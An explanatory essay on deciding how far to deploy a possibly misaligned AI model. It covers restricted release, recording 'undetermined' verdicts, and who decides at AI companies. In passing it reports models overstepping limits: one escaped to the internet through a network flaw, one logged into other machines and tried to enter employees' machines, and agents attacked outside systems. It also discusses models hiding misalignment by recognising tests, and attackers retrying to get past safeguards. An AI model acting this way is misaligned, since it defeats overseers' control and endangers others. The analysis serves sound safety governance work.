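For the doctors, hedging is better than trusting the AI if the probability of misalignment is above one-third. At 1%, trusting is clearly better, with an expected value of 0.39 against about 0.10 for hedging. The invented company also gives C a probability of 1%, but it should hedge because it could lose 1,000 instead of 0.6. The doctors' hedge is unusually good because it eliminates the loss. It works because they know the overall share of patients who need treatment, and the AI can't change that share. Restrictions on a real model also need to rely on something known that the model can't change, such as a spending limit that a bank enforces.

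Different restrictions protect against different hazards. Limiting access to trusted customers reduces misuse, but it does little about a type C model, which could cause harm while working for an honest customer. Limiting the model's permissions protects against both. Limiting scale reduces harm that grows with the number of users, but one copy with access to a critical system could still cause a disaster.

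OpenAI combined several limits for Astra. The National CIO Review reports that advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders. The model also refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests where people tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, which is a good reason to limit who can make attempts as well.

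Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may flag ordinary work as misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the flagged action. When a customer's own software is running the model, the task stops. These interruptions are part of why restricted deployment provides only 0.4 of the full benefit in the invented example.

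A developer can also restrict access to a model that falls below the developer's own danger threshold. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the June release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But the Trump administration had asked for the restriction, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would have limited access this tightly by choice.

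### Different safeguards at each stage

OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. A Chinese summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds detail about the internal stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated system with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
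| Internal deployment | The wider internet, staff messages, code and company systems, if employees allow it | Alignment, system controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever outside users connect it to | Alignment and system controls |

The order makes sense because OpenAI contains the model most tightly when it knows least about it. But the later stages depend more on alignment, which is the hardest property to verify. Under hypothesis B, each stage puts the model in new situations where the company might discover the problem. Under hypothesis C, the model may behave well at every stage until it has enough access to do serious damage.

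The isolation itself may help such a model go undetected. Chen and colleagues' game showed that tests can fail when a clue appears only in deployment, and a working internet connection might be such a clue if the model never had one during training. OpenAI has good reasons to cut the connection, since its agents used one to attack Hugging Face, but the company then learns less about how a model behaves with real access. Granting a few permissions at a time would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

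### When to widen access and when to withdraw it

A common way to decide on wider access is to wait for a period without incidents. Under the earlier assumptions about several weeks of use, a few such periods would make type B very unlikely. Type C has a 90% chance of getting through each period without a major incident, so it would take about 27 incident-free periods, or roughly three years at six weeks each, to make type C unlikely enough to justify full release. This assumes that type C is equally likely to cause a major incident in every period. If it holds back until full release, there may be no such incident before then.

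The company could instead use the test that detects C 90% of the time and gives false alarms 5% of the time. Two independent clean results would lower the probability of C to about 0.01% and make full release the best option. A condition for wider access should therefore require both a clean record and evidence that a hazardous model would be unlikely to produce.

The company should set these conditions before it sees the results. Otherwise, staff who have waited months for a release may find reasons to excuse a disappointing test. Each extension also needs its own decision, because the model's behavior when writing letters is weak evidence of how it will behave with access to a bank account.

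OpenAI has published an example of evidence for restoring access. After one of its models took misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model looked for a missing resource by logging into other running machines, and tried but failed to get into machines belonging to other employees.

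The replay shows that the new safeguards work better on problems OpenAI already knew about, but it provides less evidence about new problems. The "low severity" label is based on the actual outcome and doesn't account for what might have happened if the model had got into the other machines.

Conditions for withdrawing access are just as important. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting both deployment and development if the developer's safeguards are inadequate. Useful triggers include a serious incident, a new capability, a security flaw in the restrictions, and the discovery that an important test was invalid. The developer could also let permission expire after a fixed period unless somebody renews it, which would put the burden of proof back on those who want to continue.

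Withdrawal is only useful if it is fast enough. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. According to IT之家, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to notice the problem before giving that order. Anthropic took months to find out that its models had attacked real systems during tests, so a 35-second switch would not have helped.

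### Releasing the weights

A developer can offer a model through an online service or publish its weights for anyone to download. With an online service, the developer can monitor use, improve the safeguards and shut the model down. It can do none of this once other people have copies of the weights, because they can run the model on their own computers. They can also train it further, which may remove its safety behaviour.

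Publishing the weights is therefore a full release that can't be withdrawn, the worst choice in the earlier two-period calculation. It also rules out restricted deployment later, because limits on a company's own service don't apply to people who have their own copy. Theft has much the same effect, which is why Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 included protecting the weights.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it and lets organisations use it without sending their data to the developer. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adds that most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are not among the most capable. If a model of similar ability is already freely available, publishing another adds little danger. The case for publishing is much weaker when a model's hazards are unresolved and no other model matches its abilities.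 A developer can offer such a model as a service first and publish the weights later, but once the weights are public it can't restrict the model to that service.

### Use inside the company

Keeping a model inside the company avoids misuse by customers and leaves the company able to withdraw it. But employees can let the model edit the company's code and read staff messages, which outside customers normally can't. If a type C model used this access to weaken the monitoring or influence its successor, the damage might remain after the company withdrew it.

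OpenAI now requires separate evidence before moving a model from research to internal use. For Astra, Lehane says, the company required an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, as well as monitoring of the model's full activity, including its written reasoning. This is better than waiting to review a model until the company wants to sell it. However, type C in the invented example passes such alignment evaluations 90% of the time.

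Formal rules have been slower to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing and reducing severe risks to models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. A developer's staff may have been exposed to the hazard for months by the time the developer decides whether to release the model.

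## How should an unsettled case be recorded?

A company can use a model internally for months while nobody knows whether it is hazardous. In that time, staff join and leave, the model gets new tools, and people who took no part in the tests make decisions that rely on the results. They need a record of what the company established, what it assumed and what it left undone. The record starts with a verdict, which is "undetermined" for the invented company's model, rather than "hazardous" or "acceptably safe".

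### The case for a third verdict

The verdict "undetermined" lets assessors record that evidence is missing. With only "acceptably safe" and "hazardous" available, they would have to present missing evidence as one or the other. If the company's assessors write "acceptably safe" after the pass, a later reader won't know that the assessment could hardly detect hypothesis C. If they write "hazardous", the reader can't distinguish this model from one that has done something dangerous.

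Assessors could use the third verdict, "undetermined", to avoid blame. No model is certainly safe, so an assessor who always gave that verdict would never be wrong, but the assessments would be useless. Tying each verdict to a particular use and a stated threshold addresses this problem. The company's experts all reject full release, so that decision is settled. They disagree about whether C is unlikely enough for restricted deployment, so only that question is undetermined.

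A record can hold both a probability and a verdict that explains what kind of doubt the probability reflects. Richard Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities suggests dropping the verdict, since a figure of 1% already expresses doubt. But the same 1% could come from thousands of relevant trials or, as here, from an initial judgement that the tests did not change. More testing of the same sort would help in the first case but achieve little in the second.

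### Why a case stays open

Sometimes no test can distinguish the hypotheses. If they predict the same conduct in every situation, the model is equally dangerous under all of them and the doubt does not affect the decision. Rival accounts of a model's aims can be like this, as the earlier discussion of identifiability showed. The doubt matters when the hypotheses differ only in situations that nobody can create before release, for example because the model responds to a clue that exists only in real use. Further tests cannot help then, so the company has to limit the possible damage, change the system so that a difference would show, or refuse to use it. Unless assessors can prove that no test is possible, they should write that they know of none, because somebody may invent one later.

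In other cases, a suitable test exists but nobody has run it, as with METR's work on Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, METR tried a pre-release version on 38 of its hardest software tasks to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to set one, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. The card's summary reports only that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, so readers can learn what was missing only from the full text.

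Assessors can also disagree about evidence they all have, and their record should then state what they disagree about. An experiment might settle a disagreement over whether type C would be detectable in training, but not one over whether a loss of 20 is tolerable.

A case can stay open for more than one of these reasons. The invented company's experts disagree, and the company hasn't yet run the new test that would detect C 90% of the time.

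### What an open verdict costs

Statisticians use the term "reject option" for letting a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when it should do so. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the program should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of diagnosing tumours, where a mistake has severe consequences and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise.

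Let p be the probability that a model is hazardous, M the cost of calling a hazardous model safe, F the cost of calling a safe one hazardous, and r the cost of abstaining. The expected costs are

- "acceptably safe": p × M
- "hazardous": (1 − p) × F
- "undetermined": r.

Abstaining is cheapest when r is below both of the others, which means

r/M < p < 1 − r/F.

If both errors have a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, assessors should abstain when p is between 10% and 90%. If missing a hazard has a loss of 1,000, as it does for type C, the lower limit drops to 0.01%. The range disappears if the loss for abstaining is high enough. When both errors have a loss of 1, this happens at 0.5.

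This rule treats the loss from abstaining as fixed. That is reasonable for a tumour image, which a specialist can examine later and which has no effect in the meantime. But a model may be working for customers while the company investigates it, so the loss from leaving the verdict open depends on what the company lets the model do. The next table uses the probabilities after the pass. Each loss is the expected shortfall from the best choice the company could have made knowing which hypothesis was true.

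| While the question is open | From A | From B | From C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is in full release | 0 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 10.20 |
| The model is in restricted deployment | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Nobody uses the model | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Whatever the company writes in the record, leaving a model fully released leads to the same loss as declaring it safe, and withholding it leads to the same loss as declaring it hazardous. Abstaining leads to the smallest loss here only because the company can restrict the model in the meantime.

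The danger is greatest when doubts arise about a system already in use. Suppose the model's payoffs accrue evenly over a year and an inquiry takes three months. The expected value of those months is −2.3 if the model stays in full release and +0.04 if the company restricts it first. During the inquiry, customers may also connect the system to new tools, which makes the old test results less relevant, and come to depend on it, which makes withdrawal harder. An open verdict therefore needs an interim rule for what the model may do and an end date for that permission.

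### Third verdicts in court and in medicine

Scottish criminal courts long had a third verdict, "not proven", alongside "guilty" and "not guilty". It acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did. No statute defined the difference, and judges generally didn't explain it to juries. Researchers who ran 64 mock juries for the Scottish Government reported in 2019 that jurors had inconsistent ideas of what the verdict meant. Its defenders thought it protected people from wrongful conviction, while critics said it left innocent people under suspicion and gave victims no clear answer.

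The Scottish Parliament voted in September 2025 to abolish the "not proven" verdict for new trials from January 2026. It also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten, replacing one possible protection for the accused with another. The lesson for AI developers is that a third verdict needs its own definition and consequence. If a company allowed an "undetermined" model to do everything a "safe" one could, the verdict would cast suspicion on the model without adding any protection. But the Scottish experience is weaker evidence against a provisional verdict, because a trial has to end, while a developer can keep testing.

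The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, still has a category for unsettled cases. It sorts substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans", holds about 500 of them, nearly half of all those it has assessed. IARC states that Group 3 is not a finding of safety, and it moves exposures in and out of the group as evidence arrives. In 2016, it moved coffee from "possibly carcinogenic" to Group 3. Inhaled talc without asbestos was in Group 3 until 2024, when IARC classified talc as probably carcinogenic.

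IARC's Group 3 includes substances that hardly anyone has studied as well as some, like coffee, that researchers have studied heavily without finding convincing evidence of harm. In 2019 IARC also dropped its category for things that are probably not carcinogenic, which had only ever had one member. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether more research is likely to help. A developer could avoid this problem by recording why a case is undetermined.

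### Laying out the evidence

Intelligence analysts also have to judge between explanations when someone may be hiding the truth. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects advice he wrote for colleagues at the CIA. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a method, usually called ACH, for analysts who tend to pick a favourite explanation and look for evidence to support it.

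Analysts first list the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different views, and then list the evidence and arguments for and against each. They draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. For each row, they judge how well the item fits each hypothesis, and they set aside items that fit all of them equally well. They then work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. Finally, they check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and name future events that would change their minds.

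The method suits hypothesis C because it separates unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. Heuer warns that deception often looks unproven, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer recommends that anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" first ask whether they could expect to see any if the hypothesis were true. The answer is no for type C, which passes the company's assessment 90% of the time. He also suggests marking how easily somebody could conceal or fake each item of evidence.

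*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, which tested whether ACH improves people's judgement. Half had a half-day of training in ACH and were told to use it. Everyone then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (from 5% to 45%), 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the right answer had a probability of 46% and the next most likely tribe 31%.

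| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training made analysts more careful in some ways, but no more accurate. The experiment was too small to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction, and it used exact percentages, which real cases rarely provide. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Most of the trained analysts also departed from the method, and only five followed its instruction to choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it and ignore evidence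 in favour.

That instruction is a problem because it leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. In the invented company's case, types A and C usually pass the assessment and type B usually doesn't, so the pass counts only against B. A and C tie with no evidence against either, even though the company started with 90% for one and 1% for the other. The company can avoid this by adding the prior probabilities and filling each cell with the probability of seeing that item under that hypothesis. Heuer offers such probabilities as an optional refinement, but Bayes' rule requires them.

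Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. A company can't do this later if it records only an agreed figure, so it should keep each assessor's own number, ideally from before they discuss the case. Averaging won't correct a mistake that all the assessors share, such as assuming that the model can't recognise tests.

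### Keeping doubts on file

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, gives developers a way to record doubts about the argument itself, which have no natural place in a matrix. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look hard for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument, and to record each one along with how they resolved it. Later reviewers can then see which objections the developer considered and don't have to start again. Some defeaters will remain unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby call these residual doubts and allow a developer to go ahead despite them if it assesses the risk, consciously accepts it and records that decision.

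In the invented case, the main defeater is that the model may have recognised the assessment. If it couldn't have hidden anything, the pass would have cut the probability of C to about 0.06% instead of leaving it at 1%. A doubt that changes the result by a factor of 16 is too large to leave in a footnote. Small doubts also add up. If twenty independent doubts each have a 1% chance of undermining the argument, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does.

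People who write a safety case may list objections they know how to answer. An independent reviewer of the kind OpenAI recommends is more likely to add one that is hard to answer.

### Choosing the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates likelihood and confidence separately, whereas a single rating tends to mix them. Likelihood is the probability that something is true, and each term has a numerical range, so "very unlikely" means 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. Confidence in a finding ranges from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A finding that an event is very unlikely can therefore have high confidence, after many consistent studies, or low confidence.

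This would help the invented company, whose estimate for C is low in both likelihood and confidence. But the IPCC's ranges are too wide for the company's decision. A probability of 0.03% would justify full release and one of 0.9% would not, yet both are "exceptionally unlikely". When the possible loss is huge, the record needs actual numbers. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers understood the IPCC's wording better when the numerical ranges appeared beside it.

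The first edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, gave two different ratings for overall alignment risk. The rating was "low" in the executive summary and "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" in the detailed section. Anthropic issued corrections on 11 June but didn't fix the mismatch until 25 June, when it changed the summary to "very low". For 16 days, anyone who read only the summary had the wrong rating and could have thought that Anthropic had raised it since April.

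Anthropic also used "low" in the launch announcement, to describe Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour in automated tests. That described conduct in tests, whereas the rating in the card concerns the risk of serious harm in the world. Then in September, in the card for the next versions of the two models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", in line with its August risk report. This time the rating had really changed, but a reader who compared that card with the uncorrected one from June would have missed the change, because "low" appeared in both.

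Anthropic handled the correction well, since it published the old word, the new word and the reason. A company could prevent most such errors by storing the rating in one place and copying it everywhere else. It should also log whether each change fixes a writing error or records a new judgement.

A record of test results should also include the exact model version and test conditions, so that the results can be checked later. While assessing Mythos 5, Anthropic found a bug in a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs had used whichever type of processor was available, and this affected the scores. On a fixed processor, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from about 42 times to 61 times, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Anthropic could check that its overall picture of rapid improvement still held because it had the old scores and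 could rerun the old models.

### A sample entry

The following entry is for the invented company after its model has passed the assessment. The names, dates and limits are also invented. The first table gives the evidence for and against each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against | Before the pass | After the pass | Range among assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: acts as intended | Passed the assessment, as type A does 95% of the time | None found, but the assessment detects type C only 10% of the time | 90% | 95% | 93–95.9% |
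| B: context-dependent misalignment | Researchers have produced it in other models | Passed the assessment, as type B does only 40% of the time | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| C: pervasive misalignment | Other models behave better when they recognise a test | No confirmed case in any model; the pass doesn't count against it | 1% | 1% | 0.1–3% |

The second table holds the rest of the entry.

| Field | Entry |
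|---|---|
| System | Version 1.0, as tested on 11 January 2027, with web search and no other tools |
| Question | Is it acceptably safe for restricted deployment until 1 May 2027? |
| Verdict | Undetermined. A known test has not been run, and the assessors disagree. |
| Who gave the probabilities | For C: assessment team 1%, Reviewer 1 0.1%, Reviewer 2 3%, each in writing before they met. All three accept 4% for B. |
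| Confidence | Low. The figures for C come from judgement, and no test result has changed them. |
| Hypotheses without a probability | The model means well but makes serious mistakes. Something nobody has thought of. With 2% set aside for these, restriction still beats refusal unless their average payoff is below −7.8. |
| Residual doubt | The model may have recognised the assessment. If it could not have, the team's figure for C would be about 0.06%. |
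| Tests not done | A new test that detects C 90% of the time, with 5% false alarms. It will be ready in April and is worth up to 0.16. No repeat of the old assessment, because type C would probably pass again. |
| Decision | Restricted deployment. Its largest regret is 0.25, against 0.34 for refusal. Full release rejected, because every estimate for C is above 0.04%. |
| Dissent | Reviewer 2 would refuse. At 3%, restriction has an expected value of −0.25, and she gives the worst case more weight. She would accept restriction after a clean result on the new test. |
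| Conditions | Two hundred named business customers. No access to payment systems or to the company's own code. Staff monitor all use. |
| Owner | The head of model safety, by name, with a named deputy |
| Expiry | 1 May 2027. Access ends that day unless the owner signs a new entry. |
| Reopen at once if | The new test raises an alarm; a serious incident occurs; anyone finds a fault in the assessment; the model gets round a restriction, or the possible loss under C turns out to exceed 36; anyone proposes new tools, new customers or more training |
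| Changes to this entry | None |

The entry lets the company work out in advance what the April test could change. An alarm would raise the team's figure for C from 1% to about 15%, and the company should then withdraw the model. A clean result would persuade even Reviewer 2 to support restricted deployment, which would settle that question. But it would also lower Reviewer 1's figure to about 0.01%, low enough to favour full release, which the other two would still oppose. The company would then need a new entry for the question of full release.

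## Who inside a company should decide?

In the sample entry, the head of model safety owns the decision, and Reviewer 2 would have refused. The entry doesn't include a reason why the owner could overrule her. The owner probably also runs the team that tested the model and estimated the probability of C at 1%, and would have to admit a mistake to withdraw the model later.

### Four jobs

A release decision involves four jobs:

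- Producing evidence: designing tests, running them and reporting the results.
- Judging the risk: turning the evidence into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is.
- Accepting the risk: deciding to go ahead and answering for the consequences.
- Stopping the system if something goes wrong in use.

A person who holds two of these jobs can use one to make the other easier. An executive who wants restricted deployment and also judges the risk could lower an honest estimate of 3% for C to 1.7%, just under the 1.8% limit, and nobody could prove it because the figure rests on judgement. An executive who also runs the tests could choose easy ones or classify borderline transcripts generously. The person who approved a system also has the most reason to hesitate before stopping it.

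Dividing the jobs may leave nobody accountable, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. After a disaster, the testers may truthfully say that they only reported results, the reviewers that they only gave advice, the chief executive that they relied on experts, and the board that nobody asked it. Dividing the work also takes time, and information can get lost at each handover.

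Thompson's problem is most serious when several people share the job of accepting the risk, because each can say the others were responsible. Disagreement is still useful among the people who test a model or estimate its risk. A company can avoid the problem by having one named person accept the risk, using evidence and estimates that other people produce and that this person can't alter. NASA adopted a version of this arrangement after losing two space shuttles.

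### What NASA changed after two accidents

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints were sealed with rubber O-rings. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch of Challenger, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA on a conference call that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without the engineers, to recommend launching. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

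Mason asked Lund, whose job was to judge the risk, to think like someone accepting it. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' original recommendation or their continued opposition. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove the launch unsafe. NASA had therefore reversed the burden of proof as well as failing to pass the engineers' dissent on to those officials.

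On the commission's recommendation, NASA created a safety office that reported directly to its administrator. Columbia was still lost in 2003, after a piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The accident investigation board found that safety staff were still funded by the programmes they were checking, and that engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email reminding colleagues of NASA's posters urging staff to speak up about safety, but never sent it.

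The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would set technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, but by 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had moved most of it to engineering leaders at NASA's centres, who still had a separate chain of command from the programme managers. NASA's later rules divide the decision in much the same way as the four jobs. The programme manager formally accepts a safety risk, but the technical authority has to agree, and the people exposed to the risk, such as the astronauts, have to consent. Anyone who disagrees can take a formal dissent up the chain.

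Griffin's decision to launch a shuttle in July 2006 shows how dissent can work without a veto. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam might again come off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, and they didn't appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely. Unlike the officials in 1986, Griffin knew about the objections and took responsibility for overruling them.

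The safe return doesn't prove that he was right. Nor is NASA's later record proof that the new arrangement worked. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights through Columbia's last, and none in the 22 after that. Even at the old accident rate, 22 safe flights in a row had about a two-thirds chance of happening. NASA had also made physical changes to the shuttle, so we can't separate their effect from that of the technical authority. An AI company would also find the arrangement hard to copy, because much of the authority's power came from controlling detailed engineering standards, which don't yet have an equivalent for learned policies.

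The invented company could still divide the work the same way. The head of model safety would report the test results, the reviewers would give their own estimates, and the chief executive would sign the entry and explain why Reviewer 2's objection was rejected.

### Who decides at three AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules about who decides. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the company's later corporate filings, and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

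| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the assessments | Not specified |
| Accepts the risk | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate" governance body |
| Oversees | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | AGI Safety Council |
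| Can overrule | Board | Board; the trust can replace most directors | Not specified |

At OpenAI, a separate group advises the leadership on whether to accept a risk, but the advisers depend on the people they advise. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. OpenAI states that the leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". If the group needs a final decision, its chair makes it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but doesn't commit to recording minority views, so the chief executive might never learn that a member had objected.

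OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision, but OpenAI doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand. When the board formed the committee, OpenAI (2024) listed the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its leaders, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee later that year. Fortune (2026) reports that since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the company, and that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds a veto. The committee has to hear about a problem in time for the veto to be useful.

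The committee has since gained Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment makes the committee more likely to understand a technical objection, but he is only one member.

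OpenAI's internal arrangements are also changing. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the company brought all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group after its head of preparedness moved to other work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI wrote that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not specify when a review is compulsory.

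OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for the purposes of EU law. The framework doesn't explain what would happen if that board and the American one disagreed about a model.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two people accept the risk together. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. One of the two was the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to make sure Anthropic followed its policy. In 2024 the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. This arrangement made it clear who was accountable, but the same people judged the risk and accepted it, and they had a large stake in the company.

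Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the changes listed in its public log since then strengthen oversight but don't mention a new decision-maker (Anthropic, 2026). Since April, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the board and the trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here because a company that wants to release a model can conveniently argue that others are doing it anyway.

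Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company's success. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release against his wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. That may work for a decision that takes months, but it is too slow for an emergency.

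Even the trust's majority can lapse. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust's directors, but one of those four was vacant. The remaining directors could therefore split three against three, and the chief executive would then break the tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, and its October 2026 filing described who would control the company afterwards. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom Anthropic's trust doesn't choose. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, neither of them a founder. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support (*Anthropic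 Files Its S-1*). The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how secure the trust's powers are. Kahn (2026) expects the share sale to put increasing pressure on this arrangement (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lists three bodies that might approve a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The list uses "and/or", so readers can't tell which body decides, whether its members vote, or whether it could refuse a release that the chief executive wanted. By December 2025 Google DeepMind had issued version 3.0, which METR compared with 11 other companies' policies. METR found provisions on accountability in all 12, but it was counting stated intentions to set up oversight, which don't establish that anyone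 can stop a release.

### How many people should have to agree?

A company could ask several people to judge a release and require some number of approvals. Suppose there are five judges. Each wrongly clears a hazardous system 10% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If one approval is enough, the probability that the company releases a hazardous system is

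1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the approval must be unanimous, it is

0.1⁵ = 0.001%.

But unanimity also gives every judge a veto, so the company would block 41% of safe systems. The table includes the rules in between. Its third column assumes that the judges share half of their errors, meaning that 5% of the time they all wrongly clear a hazardous system together, and their remaining errors are independent.

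| Approvals needed | Hazardous systems released, independent errors | Hazardous systems released, half the errors shared | Safe systems blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 28% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 7.4% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

The best rule depends on the stakes. Suppose 1% of systems are type C and the rest are safe, releasing a type C system loses 1,000, and blocking a safe one loses 1. If errors are independent, requiring four approvals has the lowest expected loss, at 0.085, compared with 0.094 for a simple majority and 0.41 for unanimity. If the loss from releasing a type C system were 100,000, unanimity would be best.

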